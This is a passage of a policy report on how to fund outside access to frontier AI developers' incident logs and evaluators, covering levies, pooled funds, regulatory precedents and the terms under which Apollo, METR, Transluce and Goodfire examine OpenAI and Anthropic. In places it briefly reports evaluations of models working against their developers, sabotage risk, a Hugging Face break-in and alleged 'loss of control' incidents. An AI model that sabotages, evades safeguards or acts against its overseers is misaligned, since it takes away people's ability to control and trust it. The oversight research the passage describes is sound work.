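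A single price of $50,000 covers every cost but loses 75 of the 200 public-interest projects. Giving public-interest projects free access brings all 75 back. The office can then charge firms the price that raises the most money above the cost of serving them. At a price of *p* thousand dollars, that surplus is (*p* − 20)(100 − 0.5*p*) thousand dollars. It is highest at a price of $110,000, when 45 firms each contribute $90,000, or $4.05 million in total. Serving the 200 free projects costs $4 million, so the firms cover the marginal cost of the free tier with almost nothing left over, and levies, public budgets or donors have to provide nearly all of the fixed cost.

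Charging the most profitable commercial price is still probably a mistake, because a somewhat lower one would cost the office little and admit more firms. Raising the price from $100,000 to $110,000 gains the office only $50,000 but excludes five commercial projects. Each project is worth about $105,000 to the firm and costs $20,000 to serve, so the loss is around $425,000. An insurer priced out of the records may also set its premiums by guesswork, and such premiums don't reward careful developers.

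Firms also have a strong reason to present themselves as charities, because free access would save each of them $110,000. If 20 of the 45 firms found a university partner and entered through the free tier, the office would lose $2.2 million in fees but still have to serve them. The outside funding it needs would rise from $5.95 million to $8.15 million. Careful checks on sponsors would save many times what they cost.

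### Deciding who waits

If the office charges firms $110,000 but can raise only $5 million from other sources, it can afford about 152 free projects. It must then decide what happens to the other 48 on some basis other than price.

The simplest way to handle excess demand is a queue. If 200 teams apply every year and the office serves 152, 144 teams will be waiting after three years, almost a full year's work. Queues favour people with permanent salaries over journalists and doctoral students, who are less able to wait. They also favour whoever applies most often. The Irish survey implies nearly six applications per researcher, though some of these would be for the same project, because the portal requires a separate application for each platform. An office could allow each team one place in the queue at a time. Goanta and Iamnitchi regret that a weak application like theirs takes up space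 in the queue, and a quick check for missing documents would keep some of these applications out.

A panel can put the most valuable work first. In France, one committee considers about 750 requests a year for confidential government data and gives access to 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. This spares researchers from applying to each agency separately, and one panel for several AI developers would spare them from applying to each developer. The French committee is considering broader permissions, with continuing checks on how people use the data, to speed up the work.

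Panels tend to favour established researchers with precise proposals. This is a particular problem here because outsiders can't describe records they have never seen. For this reason, platforms under Article 40 must publish a catalogue of their internal data. A developer's catalogue could list each incident's date, the model involved, the kind of failure and the size of the log. A panel could also reserve perhaps a tenth of its places for short exploratory visits and allocate them by lottery among qualified applicants.

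Requiring security clearance would exclude more people than either. Governments normally reserve clearances for their own citizens, and applicants who have worked for a government or a developer are more likely to hold one already. Those applicants may also be more likely to share the outlook of the institutions whose records they examine. Clearance is reasonable for a transcript that contains a working attack, but requiring it for every incident log would exclude most foreign academics and nearly all reporters to protect a small number of dangerous files.

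Anyone can read a published summary, but it leaves out detail. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act already publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits, in which auditors can disagree with the companies. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives the example of Pornhub's auditor, which rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant for the second year running. But these documents don't establish whether the companies keep users safe, and they are so long and legalistic that the article's publisher built an AI search tool to help people use them.

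Summaries suit people who want to know what happened, but a developer that writes its own can leave out the detail that would have prompted a question, as OpenAI did when it omitted its agents' prompt from its report. The access office should write the summaries instead, since its reviewers have already read the logs. If good summaries answered the questions of 48 of the invented office's 200 public-interest teams, the other 152 could all begin work without waiting.

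## Levies and pooled funds paid by developers

If the hypothetical office gave all 300 projects free access, it would need $12 million a year from outside to cover its costs. It could raise the money through a levy, which is a compulsory charge on developers, set by rule, that pays for oversight or access. Developers could also pay into a pooled fund, which holds money from several payers, none of whom controls how it is spent. The money in a pooled fund can come from a levy or from voluntary contributions.

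### The case for charging developers

Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier developers should pay for outside evaluation because they create the risks and profit from the products. They draw on the economist Steven Shavell, who pointed out in 1983 that a firm engaged in a risky activity usually knows more about its dangers than anyone else but may spend too little on studying or reducing them. A compulsory charge makes the firm pay for some of the investigation it would otherwise skip. The same reasoning applies to the cost of preparing incident logs and giving outsiders access to them.

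However, a levy on revenue costs a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. It funds the search for problems but doesn't reward developers for having few of them. Developers can also pass the charge on to their customers, whom Kalkar and colleagues want to spare, though this hardly matters at the scale of the invented office. If developers with combined revenues of $100 billion paid the $12 million, the levy would take 0.012 percent of their revenue, or about three cents a year from a customer who pays $20 a month.

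### Choosing the payers and the base

New York's RAISE Act will charge only "large frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law exempts qualifying research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

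A revenue threshold excludes a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the House of Representatives, has this gap because it defines a large developer as one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals addressed mainly to the US government, would regulate a company with either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A levy with the same scope would cover the laboratory with no sales, but it would need a base other than revenue.

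A law that specifies which developers must pay also has to specify how to divide the cost among them. Suppose five developers, with revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion, fund the hypothetical office.

| Invented developer's revenue | Charge in proportion to revenue | Equal charge | Equal charge as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $6.00 million | $2.4 million | 0.0048% |
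| $30 billion | $3.60 million | $2.4 million | 0.008% |
| $15 billion | $1.80 million | $2.4 million | 0.016% |
| $4 billion | $0.48 million | $2.4 million | 0.06% |
| $1 billion | $0.12 million | $2.4 million | 0.24% |

Equal charges take fifty times as large a share of revenue from the smallest developer as from the largest. They also make the threshold matter more. A sixth company whose revenue rose to $510 million would owe $2 million, or about 0.4 percent of its revenue, compared with about $61,000 under a proportional charge. It would have good reason to delay some sales until January to stay under the threshold.

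The definition of revenue can affect what each developer pays more than the choice of formula. Suppose the largest developer earns $50 billion from AI but belongs to a group that earns $400 billion, mostly from advertising. If the levy is based on the whole group's revenue, that developer's bill rises from $6 million to $10.7 million, and the other four together pay only $1.3 million. New York counts affiliates when it decides which developers are large. If it also counts them when it divides the levy, technology conglomerates will pay for most of the oversight of their independent rivals.

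Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. If the smallest developer accounted for 30 of the 100 incidents that the hypothetical office processes in a year, its records would cost $1.14 million to prepare, at $38,000 each, but it would pay $120,000. The principle that those who create risk should pay for it, strictly applied, would require the developer to pay the larger amount. But a charge per incident report would give developers a reason to report less, and nobody yet has a measure of risk that could hold up in a billing dispute, whereas accountants already check revenue.

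### Four levies at work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Most of its money comes from an accounting support fee paid by listed companies. A 2010 law extended the fee to brokers and dealers. Each year the board draws up a budget, about $400 million for 2025, for the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve. The board then divides the listed companies' share of the fee among them in proportion to their average market value over the previous year. Operating companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing.

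Kalkar and colleagues take the PCAOB as their main model for collecting money for AI evaluations. It is a good model of an arm's-length budget, since an outside authority approves the total and a published rule divides it among the companies that pay. But those companies are not the audit firms that the board inspects, while an AI levy would come from the companies whose records are open to examination. The fee also pays only for oversight of auditors, so each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. Finally, the fee is based on market value, which would not suit developers whose shares do not trade publicly, because their value is known only when they raise money.

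Drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal year 2026, an application supported by clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and companies also paid about $440,000 a year for each approved product covered by the programme. Application fees are meant to raise a fifth of the money and the yearly fees the rest, which steadies income when few companies apply. Congress sets a starting total in law and adjusts it for inflation and workload. Small companies can get the fee waived on their first application.

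The Act also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress appropriates at least a minimum amount of ordinary public money, so legislators cannot simply replace public funding with industry's payments. A levy for AI oversight would need a similar clause if it were meant to add to a public budget.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act charges very large platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission estimates its costs and divides them in proportion to the average number of people in the EU who use each service every month. Leaving aside adjustments for services that join partway through the year, a provider with one service pays the smaller of

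*C* × *u*/*U* and 0.0005 × *N*

where *C* is the total to be raised, *u* is the service's monthly users, *U* is the combined figure for all services and *N* is the provider's worldwide net income in the previous financial year. The second expression is a cap of 0.05 percent of profit. When the cap reduces one provider's bill, the others make up the difference, up to their own caps. A provider that made no profit pays nothing.

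That cap could leave an AI levy far short of its target. Suppose the $50 billion developer in the invented example made a profit of $10 billion, the $15 billion developer made $2 billion, and the other three lost money. The two profitable companies could owe at most $5 million and $1 million, so the levy would raise no more than half of the $12 million, however the office divided it. Companies that are still building computing capacity often lose money, and their newest models may be the ones that most need monitoring.

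On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting the first supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok, after both companies challenged them. The court held that the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in the individual fee decisions. It did not object to charging platforms. It left the fees in effect for up to twelve months after the judgments became final, which gave the Commission time to correct the procedure without first returning the money.

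New York could face a similar argument. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The section does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or the number of developers, and it sets no cap. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has broad power to make rules, so it can choose the basis for the shares by regulation, and it would be wise to do so before it sends the first bill.

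The money will support the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which receives incident reports and oversees large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that DIGIT will also get help reviewing developers' safety frameworks from a new centre at Binghamton University, which the state first announced with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre's help could reduce the amount developers have to pay. But the levy covers only the cost of administering duties the law creates, and the law gives outside researchers no right to read incident logs. DIGIT could therefore charge developers for a secure system to receive their reports, but probably not for a reading room where university teams study them.

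DWT also warns that the RAISE Act could be a prime target for the federal government, which has directed its agencies to challenge some state AI laws. If a court struck down the Act, the levy would end too.

The FRONTIER Act would raise much less. It would require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, with their ownership and contact details, and pay a fee "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". Because the subsection covers only registration, the fee would not pay officials to read incident reports, license evaluators or investigate a break-in. If the bill passed and its limits on state law displaced New York's scheme, developers would stop paying for most of the oversight they received, and the Commerce Department would need public money for the rest.

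### Surpluses and unpaid bills

A levy based on a forecast will raise too much in some years. If 280 teams came to the hypothetical office instead of 300, it would spend $11.6 million and have $400,000 left. Lowering the next year's levy by that amount would save the largest developer $200,000 and the smallest $4,000. Keeping the money would build a reserve, but without a limit on the reserve, the office would have little reason to estimate its costs carefully.

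An unpaid bill does more harm when only five companies pay the levy. If the $30 billion developer refused to pay its $3.6 million, the office would lose 30 percent of its income. It could spread the loss over the other four, which would raise the largest developer's bill from $6 million to almost $8.6 million, but companies that had paid on time would reasonably object to covering a rival's debt. A reserve of $3.6 million would replace the missing payment during a year of legal action. To build it over three years, the office would have to raise the levy by a tenth, from 0.012 to 0.0132 percent of revenue.

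Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require payment in advance and enough reserves, and to set rules for refunds, unused balances and the bills of insolvent companies before any dispute arises. These safeguards matter more in AI than in banking or medicine because one failed start-up could make up a sizeable part of the levy's base.

The PCAOB can collect its fees effectively because its rules generally bar an auditor from signing a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue, and a listed company can hardly manage without that opinion. New York has an even stronger sanction, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has paid its share. But the state seems unlikely to block a model that millions of people use because of an overdue invoice, so the smaller penalties may matter more.

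Those penalties are oddly mild. Section 1428 allows $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information, but for an unpaid assessment it allows "an amount equal to the assessments owed". DWT reads this as recovery of the debt. On that reading, a developer that paid late would owe only the original assessment, unless the state also used its other penalties. If the state can instead collect the amount on top of the debt, the developer would owe twice the assessment. The FRONTIER Act is clearer and sets a penalty of $10,000 for each day a fee is late. A 30-day delay would cost $300,000, which is two and a half times the levy on the smallest hypothetical developer but only 5 percent of the levy on the largest. A surcharge set as a percentage of the levy would put equal pressure on both.

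### Proposals for a common AI fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposed that the leading developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The article put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which it compared to the average audit fee of a large American listed company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

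At that rate, a company at the bottom of the range would contribute $9.5 million, most of what the invented office needs for a year. The rate happens to match the EU's cap but applies to a very different base. A developer that spent $50 billion on data centres while losing money would owe Koivula and Tlaie's fund $25 million but could owe the European Commission nothing.

A levy based on capital spending would charge little to a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company, and could charge a great deal to a cloud company that trains no frontier model. The base would have to include rented computing, and the levy would have to avoid charging both companies for the same machines.

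The plan also relies on companies to volunteer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, bring the founders together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The plan could start quickly because it needs no legislation. But a developer that disliked the fund's choice of evaluators could stop paying, and one that never joined would still benefit from the public trust that the others had funded.

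Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, and board members have contracts with the trust rather than with Meta. Meta cannot take the money back when it loses a case, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding.

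Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory fund. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check the accounts every year and publish the results. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. The administrator would sit under the body that decides which evaluators qualify, but would have separate governors, with no role in its governance for developers or evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie, by contrast, would let industry advise their fund.

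The fees would depend on how much evaluation work a company is likely to need, based on its model families, any major changes to them and the difficulty of the assessment. A sliding scale would reduce the fees for smaller companies. Fees set this way follow the cost of the work more closely than fees based on revenue, but the administrator has to predict how hard each model will be to test, and developers can dispute those predictions every year.

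The administrator would divide the money among five budget accounts:

- core verification, for the planned evaluations and the monitoring that follows them
- a protected reserve, for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents
- shared methods and new entrants, for training, reusable tests, better access to information and grants to new evaluators
- public reporting, for compiling and publishing combined findings
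- administration and oversight, for security, audits, appeals and running the fund itself

The reserve is the most useful idea here for incident logs. The administrator would release money when documented evidence met set conditions, and neither the companies that paid into the reserve nor the evaluator who did the original work could veto the release. With such a reserve, METR and Redwood Research could have paid for the computing they used after the Hugging Face break-in, instead of relying on credits from the company under investigation.

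None of the five accounts clearly pays for university researchers or journalists to read the underlying records. The third could pay for better access systems, and the fourth would give the public combined results, but a scheme meant to support outside readers would need to name them in its budget. Otherwise, official evaluations could easily use up the whole fund.

Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan. The administrator would first rule out those without the skills or security to do the work, then compare prices only among the rest. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would be paid for each stage of work they completed, regardless of the result, so they would earn nothing extra for finding more failures.

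Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding more cautiously. In its framework, it asks governments to provide funding, or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer". It also lists a common industry fund among additional safeguards that rules "could include". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, refers to governments and industry ensuring that evaluators have funding.

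Anthropic's support for a pool is useful because the company is a likely payer, but it names no amount, no base for contributions and no penalty for staying out. A developer could meet Anthropic's central requirement, to engage at least one qualified evaluator, by hiring one directly. Independence from any one developer is also a lower standard than independence from developers as a group. If five companies voluntarily supported a fund, its evaluators could be independent of each company and still be lenient about a practice that all five shared.

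### Dependence on the payers

A regulator that needs the goodwill of the companies that fund it may hesitate to anger them. Researchers have studied this risk most closely at the FDA, where industry fees now cover about two-thirds of spending on regulating human drugs.

The drug industry has unusual leverage because the fee law expires every five years. The current version runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug makers over the fees and the review times and other goals it will aim for in return. It then sends the package to Congress. Patient groups and the public can comment, but they do not pay the fees. During the programme's first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress allowed the fees to fund some safety monitoring from 2002 and expanded this use in 2007.

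The US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

It is harder to tell whether safety suffered. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before its deadlines. Their odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times those of drugs approved at other times, and their odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the underlying data. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box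 Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the fees began. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, about 27 percent of the later drugs received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21 percent of the earlier ones. Better monitoring for side effects could explain part of that rise.

Defenders of the fees point out that delays in approving drugs also cause deaths. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee programme saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its deliberately high estimate of the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000. The Accounting Office's long-term comparison found little change in safety withdrawals, which affected 3.1 percent of new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent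 of those approved from 1993 to 2000.

Carpenter and colleagues' result concerns deadlines, which an agency funded entirely by the public could also face. The studies are therefore only weak evidence that industry's money made FDA reviewers lenient. They give more reason to worry about the terms of that funding, because the companies paying the fees helped decide which work the agency would speed up, and for ten years the fees funded none of its monitoring for harm after approval.

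That worry applies to AI more readily than the findings about speed. A drug maker cannot sell its product until the FDA finishes its review, so it will pay for a larger and faster agency. An AI developer gains little when an access office lets researchers read its incident logs sooner, and may prefer a small office with a long queue. If developers could renegotiate the levy every five years, they would probably ask to pay a lower total, have more time for redaction and share fewer kinds of records. A legislature can prevent this by setting the total through a formula that doesn't expire and letting developers comment on the budget like anyone else.

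The small number of payers makes the problem worse. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB, so it can ignore a complaint from any one of them. The largest developer pays half of the invented office's budget, and the two largest pay 80 percent. Capping any developer's share at 40 percent would hardly help, because the two largest would still supply 76 percent. The largest would pay $4.8 million, and the second would pay $4.32 million instead of $3.6 million.

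Public money would do more to limit the largest developer's share of the office's budget. If a government paid the $6 million fixed cost and developers paid the other $6 million, the largest developer would supply only a quarter of the total. Kalkar and colleagues describe a long-running precedent, the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

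*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public funding of the tests that measure frontier AI, with institutions legally insulated from the companies under evaluation. A government could still recover the cost from developers by taxing them and paying the tax into its general budget. The institutions would then have no direct financial tie to any developer, but the legislature could spend the money on something else.

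### Why fines make a poor budget

Fines fall on companies that have done something wrong, but they are an unreliable source of income. According to DWT, New York's penalties for failing to report or for giving inaccurate information start at $1 million for a first violation and reach $3 million for later ones. The hypothetical office would need four of the largest fines every year to cover its $12 million cost, and would have to close for lack of income if developers obeyed the law.

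Large penalties are no steadier as a source of funding. The European Commission charged platforms about €45 million in its first round of supervisory fees, while its single fine against X in 2025 was €120 million. A company can also appeal, so the regulator may wait years before it can safely spend the money. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. This makes sense for deterrence, since a fixed $1 million fine means little to the largest developers, but the regulator's income would then depend on which developer it fined. A fine of 0.1 percent of revenue would bring the hypothetical office $50 million from its largest developer, enough to run it for four years, and $1 million from its smallest, enough for one month.

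An agency funded by fines also has a reason to look for violations that are easy to prove, such as a late form, and to settle quickly with companies that can pay. Developers would have more reason to suspect that any record they opened to the agency could be used to raise revenue. American law avoids this problem at the PCAOB by directing the penalties it collects to scholarships for accounting students. An AI law could use penalties to fund scholarships for students of AI safety, or send them to the treasury, and pay the agency's staff from the levy.

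## Paying the evaluators and auditors who examine the records

Until a levy or pooled fund for evaluation exists, an evaluator needs a frontier developer's invitation to examine its records, and must then either take the developer's money or find other funding. In developer-pays evaluation, the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator paid by the developer may have a conflict of interest, and that one that funds its own work can still face limits on what it reports.

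### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to provoke models into misbehaving, testing safeguards and assessing alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff.

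Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, nearly 17 times the $12 million that the hypothetical access office needs to serve 300 free projects. These figures are forecasts of investment, so they don't show what Accenture will earn from Anthropic.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding, but plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators until that is in place, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic can hire other evaluators, and Accenture can do the same work for other developers.

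Accenture could lose more than its fee if it angers Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring its AI model, Claude, into large companies, and about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer and sales partner as well as its evaluator, and a damaging finding could hurt a product that Accenture's own consultants recommend. The two companies' press releases did not address this conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

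### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff, depending on their task.

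Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model that tried. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can sample its checkpoints, monitoring records and records of the model's attempts at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two organisations intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

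None of the four evaluators has the general task of reading OpenAI's incident logs. Writing about the agreements in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with the Hugging Face break-in as its example, and that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Both tasks have looked more urgent since California sued OpenAI in November. The state attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

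OpenAI has revealed more about this access than about the money. METR takes no fee. Neither ITPro nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a fee for the other three. OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with computing power, which covers part of their costs. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier terms were to pay outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and it never tied payment to their results. It is reasonable to guess that Apollo and Transluce receive fees on similar terms, but OpenAI could confirm this by publishing the amounts.

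Goodfire's potential conflict of interest goes beyond its fee. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but owners who might one day sell an evaluator still have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

### METR pays its own way

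METR relies on donations. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. These gifts included the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews provided by Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In a report on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, although it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic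 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

| Arrangement, late 2026 | Who pays | What the developer opens | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Models in training, decisions about them, and staff | Anthropic had announced no settled reporting rules in September |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic has given free tokens | Training data and measures, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts, interviews | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic may redact anything not public |
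| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing; no fee reported | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Checkpoints, records of attempts and monitoring records from one training run | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing; no fee reported | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents, approved staff | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
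| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee reported | Internal workings of models in training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

### Redaction and attestation

Apollo has published more detailed terms than OpenAI's other three evaluators, and thezvi reproduces them. Apollo will write two public reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it.

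Under an additional rule, Apollo can publish information from employees only if Apollo establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish the finding on its own authority if the monitoring records show the warning and no response, but if the decision was made in an unrecorded conversation, it needs OpenAI to confirm a fact that embarrasses OpenAI. The rule guards against a real risk, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. Most evaluators could handle that risk by labelling the claim as one employee's account, but these terms don't allow Apollo to do so.

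Apollo may also never meet the engineer, because OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Few employees would report a manager's mistake to the evaluators because, as Boise State Public Radio found, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list.

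Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to the station that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the break-in before the company dismissed him, called the new terms a retreat from that promise. OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and request statements about things they learn informally.

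METR's reviews of Anthropic show that the same kind of redaction right can have very different effects. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) counted five redactions that Anthropic had made in a later sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm, and that the public would have learned little about the risk.

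The November redactions were much heavier. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an unofficial German translation of the public report, includes the terms. Anthropic could redact any information that was not public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

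*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR saw no bottleneck likely to slow Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. An outside economist who doubts this central finding therefore can't check the step most open to challenge. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

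Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was studying. That is a serious argument for redacting training methods, but it would be weaker for an incident log, most of which would help nobody train a better model. As long as Anthropic alone decides when the argument applies, readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company.

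### The open letter and the dispute over METR

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that an evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

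These conditions would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fee, provided the amount did not depend on what Accenture found. Their joint business group is harder to defend, because it is plainly other business and the 30,000 trained staff make it look significant. METR easily meets the financial conditions, but the newspaper's list does not cover free computing or friendships, and METR's critics have focused on its personal connections.

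David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both statements can be true, because METR could have ties to investors who are not executives and to staff who give it no money.

METR has disclosed several of the ties itself. NPR reports that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such employees. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

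METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and wrote that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. The November report is a less clear example. It criticised Anthropic's public risk report, but McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions, and its finding that AI progress is speeding up supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. A sceptic like Sacks could see the November report as evidence that METR and Anthropic share an outlook.

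Some ties may be unavoidable for now. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Excluding everyone who knows an Anthropic employee would leave few people able to read the records. It makes more sense to keep people with such ties off questions about their friends' work, and to have someone without those ties check a sample of their conclusions.

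### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

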